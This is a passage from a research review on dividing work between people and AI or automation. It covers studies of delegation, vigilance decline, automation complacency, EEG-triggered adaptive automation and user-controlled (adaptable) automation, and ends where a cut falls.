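A further study with 289 participants tested whether feedback helps people delegate, since it could teach them which photographs they tend to get wrong. Half of them saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every photograph. They delegated 12.4 percent of photographs, compared with 12.0 percent for those without feedback, and were not measurably more accurate. But the study was a poor test of feedback, because accuracy in both groups was only about 54 percent, far below that in the earlier studies, and half of the participants delegated at most one photograph.

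### How far the AI's advantage extends

The AI's success as a delegator depended on its calibration. On photographs from the collection its developers had used to train it, its average confidence score was 0.769, almost exactly its accuracy of 77 percent. Fügener and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with blurrier photographs. The AI's accuracy fell to 54 percent, while people working alone got 48.1 percent right and people who could delegate got 51.2 percent. When the AI delegated every photograph with a confidence score below 0.50, the pair reached about 63 percent. That threshold was the best of many tried afterwards, but with any threshold below 0.95 the pair did better than both the AI and the people.

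On some other tasks, the AI has no such advantage. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an interface that combines the two kinds of allocation. The AI splits a question into parts and answers each. The person has to respond to the parts where the AI's confidence is low, and can choose whether to review the rest. On safety questions designed to mislead the AI, every method of estimating its confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, so the AI would be choosing parts for human review more or less at random. The optional review would then be the only protection against its confident errors.

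People may also find it harder to judge what to delegate to a language model than to an image classifier. *SCAN* (2026), a framework for dividing tasks with generative AI, argues that beginners mistake fluent writing for reliable content, and so delegate work that needs human judgement while keeping routine work that the machine could do. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) adds that when an AI works through many steps by itself, users have fewer chances to step in, so more depends on what they delegated at the start and how they check the result. Both arguments plausibly extend what Fügener and colleagues found, but neither is an experimental result.

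### How people perform when the AI delegates to them

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what Fügener and colleagues had only calculated. Their 196 participants each classified 20 distorted photographs as one of 16 kinds of object. The AI used a form of learning to defer, trained on earlier human answers. One group knew that the AI had delegated their photographs to them, a second received delegated photographs without knowing it, and a third received a random selection.

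| Group | Accuracy (%) | Satisfaction (1–5) | Confidence in own ability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated photographs, informed | 84.5 | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Delegated photographs, not informed | 83.7 | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random photographs | 67.1 | 3.35 | 4.63 |

The AI would have been right on only 60 percent of the delegated photographs. When people answered those and the AI answered the rest, the team's accuracy was 80.0 percent, compared with 75.8 percent for the AI alone. Knowing that a machine was assigning the work made no measurable difference to accuracy, satisfaction or confidence. This supports using answers people gave before any AI was involved, as many simulations do.

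But the groups saw different photographs, and the AI had picked the delegated ones because people tend to get them right, so the result doesn't show that delegation made people better at classifying photographs. A plain uncertainty threshold doesn't account for people's strengths, so someone who receives the cases the AI is unsure about might well feel less competent rather than more.

Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the higher accuracy to people's greater confidence in their own ability. But they measured that confidence after the task, so people may have felt capable because they had done well with the photographs. The link between confidence and satisfaction is more convincing, since people have an obvious reason to enjoy a task they feel good at.

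### Information that helps people delegate

To delegate well, a person needs to know their own chance of error and the AI's, the same two quantities that Chow's rule uses. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) gave 240 participants information about each. The task was to judge whether each of 12 Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, based on their age, education, occupation and working hours. For each case, participants first decided whether to delegate it to an AI that was better at the task than they were.

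One group could look up how income varied with each attribute, such as the share of people in an occupation who earned more than $50,000. Another could look up how accurate the AI was for people with each attribute. A third group had both kinds of information, and a control group had neither. Either kind alone raised the combined accuracy of person and AI by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Having both raised it by 7.2 points.

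Participants with both kinds of information did not delegate significantly more cases than the control group, so Spitzer and colleagues conclude that these participants were better at choosing which cases to delegate. Either kind alone seems to have affected how much people delegated. Those who knew only about incomes felt more capable and kept more cases, while those who knew only about the AI's accuracy delegated more. These two groups differed by 1.8 cases out of 12.

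Other information may also help. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people did better after seeing how certain the AI was about each case, or after learning about AI in general. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with AI, describes a study in which people who knew more about AI made delegation choices more consistent with their own assessments. But Fügener and colleagues showed that such consistency helps little if the assessments are wrong.

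People with both kinds of information, however, reported a higher mental load than the control group, mostly because of the information about the AI. They also had to spend at least ten seconds on each case. Delegating saved them no work, because they later had to judge all 12 cases themselves. Readers who check two women's images a minute would have much less time to consult such tables, and might stop looking at them after the first hour.

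### Delegation over a longer session

Most of these experiments measured accuracy, and none of the published results show how detection changed over a long watch. Hemmer and colleagues' task took about ten minutes, and Spitzer and colleagues' took about 20. Fügener and colleagues' participants took nearly an hour, and Thropp and colleagues give about 80 minutes for each of their tasks. Both studies' tasks were long enough for a decline like the one Mackworth saw after 30 minutes, but the published results are averages over the whole task. Fügener and colleagues showed each person the photographs in a different random order, so they could compare the first 25 with the last 25 to see whether people classify or delegate worse as they tire.

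Le Blanc and colleagues found that people tended to do worst in the first run of the day and best in the third, which suggests a mixture of practice and fatigue. They had too few data to compare early and late performance within a run.

The photograph experiments also did not test waiting for a rare signal, the task that is hardest on attention, because every photograph needed an answer. Participants who delegated a photograph never saw the AI's answer, so they could not catch its mistakes. Hemmer and colleagues' figures imply that their AI would hand over only about one photograph in six, yet participants received 20 such photographs almost in a row. In a real job with that AI, they would have spent the time between these photographs waiting, doing something else or checking the AI's work.

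Choosing case by case might protect attention, because the person has to look at every case before deciding whether to delegate it. A scan reader, for example, would keep seeing ordinary images as well as doubtful ones. But looking at every case also means that delegation saves less work, so the reader may tire sooner. A tired reader would also have to notice that they were tired in order to delegate more, which is another judgement about their own ability.

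## Does handing work back to people keep them watchful?

An adaptive system can hand some of the work back to people at set times, or when a measurement suggests that their attention has dropped, so that they don't have to notice their own tiredness. Researchers have tested this since the 1990s, mainly in simulated flying and air traffic control. A spell of manual work seems to help people notice the automation's later failures, but it is much less certain that the spell has to come at a particular moment.

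### Complacency in a flight simulator

The case for handing work back to people begins with complacency about automation, which *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) demonstrated in the laboratory. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

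In one experiment, people worked with an automated routine that caught some malfunctions and missed others. For some people, the share it caught stayed constant, either low or high. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the routine missed. Parasuraman and colleagues present this as the first experimental evidence that complacency about automation harms performance.

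The constant condition included routines with low reliability, so the machine didn't have to be nearly perfect for this to happen. Perhaps people stop checking a steady routine once they have decided how reliable it is, while changes in reliability give them a reason to keep checking.

When people had nothing to do except monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This separates complacency from the decline that Mackworth saw, because his observers had only one task (apart from those who also listened for a telephone). The people in the flight simulator could detect the failures, but missed them when steering and fuel competed for their attention. Missed failures are only indirect evidence of complacency, because they don't show how often people checked the automation or how often they should have.

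A scan reader who judges the cases the AI refers and is also responsible for those it keeps has competing tasks too. The AI counts as constant-reliability automation if its error rate stays the same from hour to hour.

### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a remedy with similar tasks. Over three 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed fuel while monitoring an automated task that tracked the state of the engines. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, people did this only if their monitoring had fallen short of a set standard until then. Control groups left the engine task to the automation throughout.

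During the first 40 minutes, all the groups noticed few of the automation's failures. After the ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups noticed significantly more during the remaining 40 minutes of automatic control. Nobody tested how soon people would have needed another turn at the engine task, but the improvement was well worth ten minutes in 90. The experiment is also unusually direct evidence on the problem of confident errors, because it measured how many of the machine's unannounced failures people caught.

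The experiment can't show which trigger is better. Both methods returned the task at the same moment, and the performance rule only determined who received it. Detection was low in every group by then, so most people in the performance group probably qualified. The two groups would then have had almost the same treatment, so it makes sense that both improved.

It is also unclear why manual control helped. It may have worked as a break from monitoring, much as half an hour's rest restored performance on Mackworth's clock. It may have given people back the feel for the process that Bainbridge thought operators lose. Or people may have come across malfunctions while doing the task themselves, which reminded them that malfunctions happen. The control groups had no interruption, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. An extra group that spent the ten minutes resting or on an unrelated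 task would have helped to do so.

If any interruption keeps people watchful, a clinic could simply schedule more breaks. But if people need recent practice at the automated task, the work they get back has to resemble the work the machine normally does.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation that reproduces several of these findings, including the benefits of variable reliability and of occasionally returning control to people. The simulation is a network of simple units that learns from examples by strengthening or weakening the connections between units. Its success therefore suggests that complacency could be a learned habit that different experience can partly undo. But this is only modest support, since other models might reproduce the same findings.

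The performance rule would be hard to use outside the laboratory. An experimenter who plans the automation's failures can count how many a person misses. An AI at work has no such list of its errors, because it would have corrected any it detected.

### Manual flying on a schedule

In *The Effects of Adaptive Automation on Pilots' Flight Control Performance*, Lyu, Li and Lee (2023) fixed the handovers in advance, so they didn't need any measurement. Their 26 student pilots each made two flights in a simulator of a small aircraft, the Cessna 172. On one flight, the autopilot flew the whole cruise. On the other, it switched off after 10 minutes and again after 30, and the student flew by hand for two minutes each time. After 42 minutes the engine shut down, and the student had to keep the aircraft steady while it came down. Half the students made the fully automatic flight first. None knew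 when the engine would fail, or whether they would have to take over before that.

| Measure | Autopilot throughout | Two manual spells |
|---|---|---|
| Average roll after the failure (degrees) | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| Average pitch after the failure (degrees) | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Variance of roll after the failure | 251 | 127 |
| Variance of pitch after the failure | 115 | 59 |
| Glances at the attitude indicator during the cruise | 61 | 139 |
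| Glances at the altimeter during the cruise | 34 | 73 |
| Glances out of the window during the cruise | 1,020 | 860 |

Roll is the aircraft's sideways tilt and pitch is the tilt of its nose up or down, so lower figures mean a steadier descent. The difference in average pitch could be due to chance, but the others were statistically significant. The variances should be read cautiously, because they differed enormously between students and a few very unsteady descents could have strongly affected the averages.

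The four minutes of manual flying also gave the students practice at the skill that the emergency tested, so they may have flown better because of that practice rather than because they had been more attentive beforehand. The test also required little vigilance, since an engine failure is hard to miss.

The eye movements are more informative about attention. Lyu and colleagues had usable recordings from 21 students and left out the manual spells, so all the glances in the table come from when the autopilot was flying. After flying by hand, students looked more than twice as often at the instruments that show the aircraft's tilt and height, though this may be because they expected to fly by hand again. They looked out of the window less, which Lyu and colleagues suggest may reflect less daydreaming. A preset schedule therefore seems able to change where people look for some time after each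 handover. The experiment didn't test whether the students would also have noticed a subtle fault sooner.

### The engagement index

A fixed schedule does not account for differences between people. One pilot may still be alert after 30 minutes, while another may have stopped paying attention after 15. Some researchers have therefore tried to detect drops in attention from brain signals recorded by electroencephalography (EEG).

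The usual measure is the engagement index that Bailey and colleagues also used, 20 × beta / (alpha + theta). Beta waves are the fastest of the three and theta waves the slowest. Beta activity is thought to increase with alertness, and alpha and theta activity with drowsiness. If beta power is 6 and alpha and theta together make 20, the index is 6. If alpha and theta grow to 24 while beta stays the same, the index falls to 5. The factor of 20 only changes the scale, and some versions leave it out. The evidence is not entirely consistent, since some researchers have found more alpha activity in alert people than in drowsy ones.

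A biocybernetic system reads a signal like this one and changes the task in response. Mikulka, Scerbo and Freeman studied such systems in vigilance tasks in *Effects of a Biocybernetic System on Vigilance Performance* (2002). *Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters* (Freeman, 2000) reports a 40-minute experiment with one such system and 70 students. Pairs of white lines flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second, and the students had to report the occasional pair that was taller than the rest. The pairs appeared 20 times a minute at first, and the system could change this rate to 60 or 6.

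Under negative feedback, the lines came faster when a person's engagement fell clearly below its usual level, and slower when it rose clearly above. The rule worked like a thermostat by giving a drifting person more to respond to. Positive feedback reversed the rule, so the lines slowed when engagement fell and a drifting person had even less to do.

*An evaluation of an adaptive automation system using a cognitive vigilance task* (Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues, 2004) used the same two rules in a visual search. For 40 minutes, people looked for a green letter K that appeared once a minute among two, five or nine other items. Under negative feedback, the display became more crowded when engagement fell and less crowded when it rose.

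Both experiments gave each participant a yoked partner.

| Who received the changes | Share of tall lines detected | Search for the letter K |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback, own signals | Rose over the session | No decrement |
| Negative feedback, yoked partners | Dipped, then rose | No decrement |
| Positive feedback, own signals | Fell below half, then levelled off | Decrement |
| Positive feedback, yoked partners | Fell below half, then levelled off | No decrement |

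People under negative feedback held up well in both experiments, but so did their partners, for whom the changes had nothing to do with their own state. The brain signals may therefore not explain the result. Freeman suggests that the pattern of changes may have kept people alert, and adds that the result needs replication.

In the letter search, a trigger could apparently do harm, because people under positive feedback got worse while partners who saw the same displays did not. The harm seems to have come from making the task less demanding just when a person's engagement was falling. On this evidence, badly timed changes are worse than changes at unrelated moments, but well-timed changes are not clearly better. The evidence on well-timed changes is weaker. In the letter search, the performance of the negative-feedback group's yoked partners did not decline over time, which left little for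 better timing to improve. The line experiment had only ten people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Changing the rate is not enough by itself to keep detection from falling, however. Freeman gave another group the rates from the positive-feedback group in random order, and their detection also fell somewhat. The rate of the lines affects detection directly, which complicates the comparison. People who saw six pairs a minute throughout detected a larger share of the targets than people who saw 60. If negative feedback produced more slow periods, both the participants and their partners would have had an easier task.

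In the groups with a constant rate, people who saw 60 pairs a minute scored higher on the engagement index and responded faster than the slower group, but they missed more targets. A system that keeps the index high may therefore keep people aroused without helping them detect targets. The two groups did not differ in sensitivity, but the fast group was more cautious about reporting a target. Both groups became more cautious as the session went on, as in many other studies of vigilance.

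A change of task may rouse people whatever its cause. With a constant 60 pairs a minute, the index stayed between 5.7 and 5.9, but in the groups whose rate kept changing, it was between 7 and 9 during the fast periods. This is only a hint, because the index tracked detection loosely.

In a further experiment with 40 students, Freeman let the index control how much taller the targets were, and so how easy they were to see. This time the direction of the feedback made no clear difference. People found 61 percent of the targets in the first ten minutes and 43 percent in the last. A tone that sounded whenever a person missed a target did help. People who heard it detected more of the medium and large targets than people who heard the same tones at times unrelated to their own misses, and they responded in 614 milliseconds on average instead of 688. Telling people about their mistakes helped more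 than adjusting the task based on their brain waves, but it has the same drawback as the performance rule, because someone has to know the right answer at the moment of the miss.

### Air traffic controllers

*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar system with 14 professional Italian air traffic controllers. Each controller supervised two 45-minute simulations of traffic at Munich airport, in random order, with about 100 aircraft and very few conflicts in each. In one, the automation stayed at its highest level and resolved problems by itself. In the other, a computer estimated the controller's vigilance from EEG signals and chose every five minutes between that level and a much lower one.

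At the lower level, controllers had to accept each aircraft by hand, deal with predicted conflicts, and answer questions about the traffic. Their sector also became larger, and the display highlighted any aircraft they hadn't looked at for a while.

The computer learned to score each controller's vigilance separately, from 0 to 1, using a 15-minute trial. It treated the first five minutes, when the researchers asked two questions about the traffic, as an example of high vigilance and the last five as an example of low vigilance. During the main simulations, the average score was 0.51 with adaptive automation and 0.42 with fixed automation. Controllers spent 39 percent of the time in a low-vigilance state with adaptive automation and 60 percent with fixed automation. Between the first and last five minutes, the score fell by 21.4 percent with adaptive automation and 49.9 percent with fixed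 automation. The researchers had too few controllers to test this last difference statistically.

These differences are large, but they are in brain signals. Di Flumeri and colleagues could not measure performance, because fully automatic control left the controllers with almost no actions to score. The vigilance score was also both the main outcome and the trigger for giving the controller more to do. Unsurprisingly, a busier person's brain activity looked less like the end of a monotonous quarter of an hour. The controllers may well have been more watchful, but confirming that would require a separate test of detection.

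The eye-tracking results could have served as that separate check, but they are mixed. Controllers looked at newly arrived aircraft slightly sooner with adaptive automation, but the lower level of automation highlighted aircraft that nobody had looked at, which could explain this without any gain in vigilance. The researchers had planned to treat frequent fixations as a sign of vigilance. When they found slightly fewer with adaptive automation (4.3 a second, compared with 4.6), they interpreted the lower number as a sign of more careful looking. Questionnaires about workload and mind-wandering showed no significant differences.

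Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no group whose automation changed at random. They expect that random changes would also reduce the fall in vigilance, but less effectively. Given the results with yoked partners, that expectation needs to be tested. Four of the authors also worked for the company BrainSigns and had patented the algorithm used to calculate the score.

### Does the moment matter?

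Researchers have tested the value of timing most directly in simulations where one person supervises several drones. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes two such experiments from 2011 and 2012. The automation did more when a person's performance dropped below a threshold and less when their performance recovered. People analysed images better this way than with a fixed level of automation.

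That improvement could have come from well-timed changes, or simply from occasional changes whatever their timing. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) compared these explanations in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* by changing the level of automation based on performance for one group and after set amounts of time for the other. The groups' performance did not differ significantly.

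This result is consistent with the view that any change will do, but doesn't establish it, because the performance-based group also had significantly more changes. If changes make people more alert, the extra ones should have given that group an advantage, so its failure to do better would count against its timing. But changes may also distract people, and distraction from the extra ones could have hidden a real benefit from good timing. A non-significant difference also doesn't prove that the two methods work equally well. Ruff and colleagues recommend a follow-up with yoked participants, which would give both groups the same number of changes.

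Timing mattered in a 2003 tracking experiment that O'Hara and Higgins describe. Students kept a moving marker on target by hand. Those who received automatic help when their EEG indicated a rising workload tracked better and found the work easier than those who received help on a partner's schedule or at random.

The results may differ because the switches had different purposes. The tracking system relieved people who had too much to do, and such help is of little use once the busy period has passed. The engine task went back to people who were not paying enough attention to it. A handover some minutes early or late might restore their attention almost as well, especially if its effect lasts as long as it did in the 1996 experiment. But nobody seems to have compared both kinds of switch in the same experiment.

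Other experiments in the review are harder to interpret. In one, people who supervised drones and ground vehicles were better at noticing changes on a map, and reported a lower workload, when a target-recognition aid came on only after their own detection had been poor than when it ran all the time. But they presumably did more of the recognition themselves when the aid wasn't always on, so the amount of manual work may have mattered more than its timing. In another drone experiment, help triggered by several bodily signals improved performance by 50 percent compared with no help at all, but constant help might have done the same.

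Frequent switching could also disrupt the task. The paper on that last experiment warns that this could happen if the automation level follows physiological signals too closely, because they can change very quickly. In Freeman's experiment with targets of different heights, the system changed the height about seven or eight times a minute. That rate is tolerable for lines on a screen, but nobody could hand over control of an aircraft that often.

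### When hard cases set the schedule

Uncertainty-based allocation also hands work back to people, so it might keep them watchful as a side effect. But it refers cases based on their difficulty, so the person reviewing them is like a yoked partner, receiving work on a schedule unrelated to their own attention.

If timing makes little difference, this is a minor drawback. The yoked partners in the negative-feedback groups did about as well as the people whose brain signals controlled the changes, and Lyu and colleagues' preset handovers altered where pilots looked. If timing does matter, referrals will often miss the periods when the reader most needs them. Suppose a reader's attention drifts for ten minutes in every hour, and referrals arrive at unrelated times. With 30 referrals an hour, about five will fall within those ten minutes, and the first will probably come within a couple of minutes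 of the drift starting. With one referral an hour, the chance that it falls within the drift is only about one in six.

The schedule could also be worse than a random one. During a long run of easy scans, the AI refers nothing, so the reader has little to do and no handovers to break the monotony. This resembles positive feedback, the only arrangement that produced a decrement in the letter search, although here the lack of handovers would result from the easy scans rather than the reader's own state. When many hard cases come together, the AI sends extra work to a reader who is already busy and alert.

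The kind of work that people get back may matter as much as when they get it. In the 1996 experiment, participants did the whole engine task for ten minutes, including the ordinary readings, and were afterwards better at catching the automation's mistakes in it. When an AI refers a scan, the reader gets one doubtful case and the AI keeps the routine ones. This may keep the reader awake without giving them any practice at noticing what is wrong in a scan that the AI classifies as clear. The clinic's closest equivalent to the engine task would be a run of ordinary scans that the reader judges alone, which a rule based on uncertainty would not hand over.

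## What did experiments comparing adaptive with adaptable allocation find?

Few experiments have directly compared adaptive with adaptable allocation. Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski (2025), in *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, report that Calhoun (2022), in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, found about ten publications on adaptive automation for every one on adaptable automation. In the experiments that compared the two, the adaptive system reallocated work based on brain signals, task performance, preset events or a person's distance from a robot. None used the machine's uncertainty, so they provide only indirect evidence for the clinic's choice.

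### Brain signals against a button

The comparison with the fullest published detail comes from Bailey and colleagues, who ran two experiments with 40 students each and analysed 36 from each. The students did three tasks at once, in three trials of 15 minutes:

- Tracking. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on a cross. This task alternated between manual and automatic.
- Fuel. They turned pumps on and off to keep two tanks at 2,500 gallons.
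- Monitoring. They watched four gauges. When a pointer strayed too far, a red light normally came on and the automation corrected it. If no light came on, the automation had failed, and the student had ten seconds to press a key.

The monitoring task resembles catching an AI's confident errors, because students got no warning when the automation failed. But it failed far more often than a clinic would tolerate, missing 10 percent of the stray pointers for some students and 35 percent for others.

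In the first experiment, the tracking task switched between manual and automatic control when a student's engagement index, based on brain signals, moved away from the level recorded during 20 minutes of practice. In the other, students pressed the space bar to hand tracking to the machine for ten seconds, the average length of an automatic spell in the first experiment. Half the students in each experiment were yoked partners.

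| Average over the three trials | Own brain signals | Yoked partners | Own button | Yoked partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation failures detected (%) | 86.6 | 77.1 | 88.8 | 81.7 |
| Display readings recalled (%) | 68.1 | 60.7 | 64.4 | 71.1 |
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel error | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |
| Workload (0–100) | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

Bailey and colleagues compared the students whose brain signals controlled the switches with those who pressed the button, leaving out the yoked partners. The button group detected 2.2 percentage points more failures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The only significant difference was in workload, which was about 15 points higher in the button group.

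This comparison is weaker than a single experiment would have been, and it doesn't show that the two schemes keep people equally watchful. Each group took part in a different experiment, so students weren't randomly assigned to brain signals or the button. Only the brain-signal group wore electrodes, and only the button group had to learn when to ask for help. With about 18 people in each group and widely varying detection rates, the comparison could also have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

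The yoked partners provide cleaner evidence about workload because they had the same amount of automation at the same moments as the students with the button. The students with the button still rated their workload 13 points higher and managed the fuel significantly worse. These differences must therefore come from having to decide when to press the button and then press it. Besides doing the three tasks, those students had to judge whether the tracking was going badly enough to need help.

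In the brain-signal experiment, by contrast, students did not differ significantly from their partners on any of the three tasks or in workload. The adaptive system therefore seems to lower workload by sparing people the decision, and there is little sign that brain signals led to good timing. An AI that refers cases based on its own uncertainty would also spare people the decision, without needing electrodes.

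The design also made user control unusually laborious, because a student had to press the space bar six times to automate tracking for one minute. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that longer periods of automation, or periods whose length the user sets, might have suited people better. Most students kept tracking automatic for only about 7 percent of the time, although a few reached 40 percent. Those who pressed more often tracked worse and reported a higher workload. Bailey and colleagues conclude that invoking the automation distracted them, but the students could equally have pressed more often because they were tracking badly and needed help.

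The automation's reliability affected monitoring more than the choice of scheme did. In the button experiment, students caught 90.9 percent of failures when the automation failed often and 79.6 percent when it failed less often. That difference of 11.3 percentage points is about five times as large as the difference between the brain-signal and button schemes.

### Awareness of the displays

After each trial the screen went blank and the students reported the current values of five displays. In the brain-signal experiment, students who scored high on a questionnaire about complacent attitudes to everyday automation recalled 54.5 percent correctly, compared with 73.3 percent for low scorers. High scorers did worse mainly among the yoked partners. When the switches followed students' own brain signals, high and low scorers recalled about equally well. This is some of the best evidence that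 matching switches to a person's state can help, but it comes from 36 people split into four small groups.

The journal version, *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006), also reports that students were more aware of the gauge settings with the brain-driven system than with the button. In the manuscript written for NASA, recall over all the displays did not differ significantly, so the finding may depend on which displays are counted. Remembering a reading is also different from noticing a fault, and the button group recalled slightly fewer readings but caught slightly more failures.

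The trials lasted 45 minutes in total, long enough for Mackworth's decline to appear, but with short breaks for questions between them. Bailey and colleagues included trial number in their analysis, and the only change over time they report is that recall improved in the brain-signal experiment, from 50 percent to 66 and then 77. They suspected that the extra workload of using the button would harm performance in longer sessions.

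### Four hours in a simulated control room

A Swiss experiment published in 2012 used sessions long enough to test that suspicion. Its 36 participants trained for three hours on a simulation of a highly automated industrial process, then worked for four hours, partly in quiet and partly under noise. The automation changed its share of the work in response to specified events in one group and to the operator's performance in another. In the third group, operators made the changes themselves.

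No scheme had a clear advantage in performance. Operators who controlled the automation themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident. Those with the performance-based system reported the highest workload, fatigue and anxiety of the three groups. The workload result is nearly the reverse of Bailey and colleagues' finding that people with control had the higher workload.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A student with a joystick has to keep tracking while deciding whether to press the button, but a process operator has more time to think between actions. The performance-based trigger may also be stressful because each intervention signals to operators that their work was inadequate. This is a guess, but it fits the finding that the event-based system, which did not respond to performance, did not bring the same fatigue and anxiety.

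Uncertainty-based referral resembles the event-based system because it responds to the case, not to the reader's performance. The result is therefore mildly reassuring about referral, at least on stress. However, the event-based operators managed less actively than the group with user control. If active management helps people stay attentive over hours, referral would lack that benefit.

The experiment resembles a real shift more closely than any of the other direct comparisons. But it divided only 36 people into three groups, and its main results compare the schemes with one another rather than the first hour with the fourth. Operators can also inspect and adjust a system often and still miss a rare fault. The researchers called the advantages of user control marginal, and added that a user-controlled system may be easier to design.

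Good performance-based triggers are hard to design. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell compared several, using data from three process-control experiments with 88 people in total. They varied which task was monitored, the baseline for judging performance, and how large a lapse had to be to activate the trigger. No version worked convincingly. The triggers were better at avoiding misses than false alarms, so they were more likely to provide help when it wasn't needed than to withhold it when it was. An experiment that compares user control with such a trigger may therefore underestimate how well adaptive allocation could work with a better one.

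### Supervising drones

Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues compared adaptive and adaptable allocation in 2012, using a simulation in which one person supervises several drones. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes the experiment. Participants analysed images with automated help while doing several other tasks. In some trials, the automation's share of the image work depended on their performance. In others, they could change it at any time in an on-screen window. Everyone tried both schemes, so differences between people could not explain the result.

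With user control, participants did slightly better on a separate change-detection task but took slightly longer to analyse the images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating keeps people involved and alert to unexpected events, but that managing the automation takes time. Kidwell and colleagues concluded more generally that user control can reduce complacency and raise workload.

The change-detection result is the most favourable one for the idea that choosing protects attention, because the benefit appeared in a task whose automation people weren't controlling. But the experiment had no yoked condition, so it can't separate the effect of choosing from the effect of the levels people chose. In the team's first experiment with a performance-based rule, the automation's share rose more often than it fell. People did better with more help, which apparently made the threshold for reducing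 it harder to meet, so they tended to stay at a high level. The team later changed the rule to make reductions easier. If participants chose a different amount of help than such a rule would set, they also had a different amount of time for their other tasks.

The choices also varied with personality. Highly extraverted participants picked the highest level, at which the automation acted unless they vetoed its recommendation, while less extraverted participants picked a middle level, at which it waited for their consent. Two readers in the same clinic with adaptable allocation could therefore have quite different jobs, one mostly approving recommendations and the other mostly watching for mistakes.

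### Keeping track of who has the task

A person needs to know which work the machine is doing at each moment. In *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, Montgomery (2001) measured this awareness by counting mode errors, which occurred when people pressed keys for a task the machine had already taken over. Seventeen students controlled the water levels of two reservoirs while responding to a coloured bar and resetting any of four gauges that passed a red line. The machine could take over only the gauge task.

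Each student worked under five rules. Under one, the student decided when to switch the gauges between manual and automatic control. Under the other four, the computer automated the gauges when the student's performance fell below a standard. The standard covered either the reservoirs alone or all the tasks. Under two of these four rules, the student decided when to take the gauges back, and under the other two, the computer returned them.

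Students caught 86 percent of the gauge readings that needed a reset when they controlled the automation themselves, and 93 to 95 percent when the computer switched it according to performance on all the tasks. Montgomery attributes the higher detection mostly to greater reliance on the machine, since students used automation much less when the choice was theirs, so the result doesn't show that the computer kept them more alert. The students also had a reason to handle the gauges themselves, because they earned 20 points for each one they reset and nothing for those the machine reset. Students with full control scored 1,714 points on average, compared with 1,367 under the rule that relied most on automation. When Montgomery also gave them points for the machine's resets, the scores were almost identical, at 1,872 and 1,869.

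The advantage of user control was clearer in the mode errors. When students made the switches themselves, they pressed a gauge key by mistake on 1.4 percent of the screen updates during which the machine had the task. The average was 6.1 percent when the computer automated the task and the student took it back, and 9.4 percent when the computer made both changes. People seem to keep better track of who is doing a task when they make the handover themselves.

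In a further experiment with 18 students, Montgomery tried a compromise in which the computer sounded a tone when it was time to switch and the student pressed the key. Students no longer made more mode errors when tasks switched in both directions than when the computer only took tasks away. When the tone sounded only after performance had kept falling, students scored about as many points as when they had full control of switching. Prompting people to press a key may therefore preserve much of the benefit of letting them make the change themselves.

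Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, found something similar with 40 people in a simulated air traffic control task. A computer judged workload from performance on a gauge-monitoring task, then either suggested or imposed a change in automation. While the automation was on, people performed better if the computer had suggested it. Clamann expected that having to accept suggestions would hurt performance when the automation helped with analysis or decisions, but found no evidence of this. The computer always took the initiative, so the experiment did not test full user control.

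Neither researcher tested sustained attention. Montgomery's monitoring periods lasted less than ten minutes, which Montgomery considered probably too short for vigilance to decline. Gauge readings also needed a reset about four times in every ten screen updates, whereas monitoring is hard when such signals are rare.

### Returning manual work, whoever decides

*Operator versus computer control of adaptive automation* (Molloy, Wong and colleagues, 1993) reports that, in flight-simulation experiments from the early 1990s, occasional short returns to manual control reduced the poor monitoring that comes with long periods of automation. The benefit lasted for some time afterwards, and the experiments found no evidence that it depended on the logic that triggered the switches.

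This agrees with the 1996 experiment, in which ten minutes of manual control helped people catch later failures regardless of which rule had returned the task to them. It suggests that regular manual work matters more for monitoring than who or what decides when it happens. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Very long or very short cycles of automation were also less effective in the same series.

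If manual work does matter most, user control has a practical problem, because people seldom change the level of automation they have chosen. The students in Bailey and colleagues' study mostly did the tracking task manually, so they got plenty of practice. But someone who leaves the automation on would work manually only if they remembered to ask for it. An adaptive system can impose periods of manual work, as long as its trigger returns ordinary work as well as doubtful cases.

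### A robot that adjusts its speed

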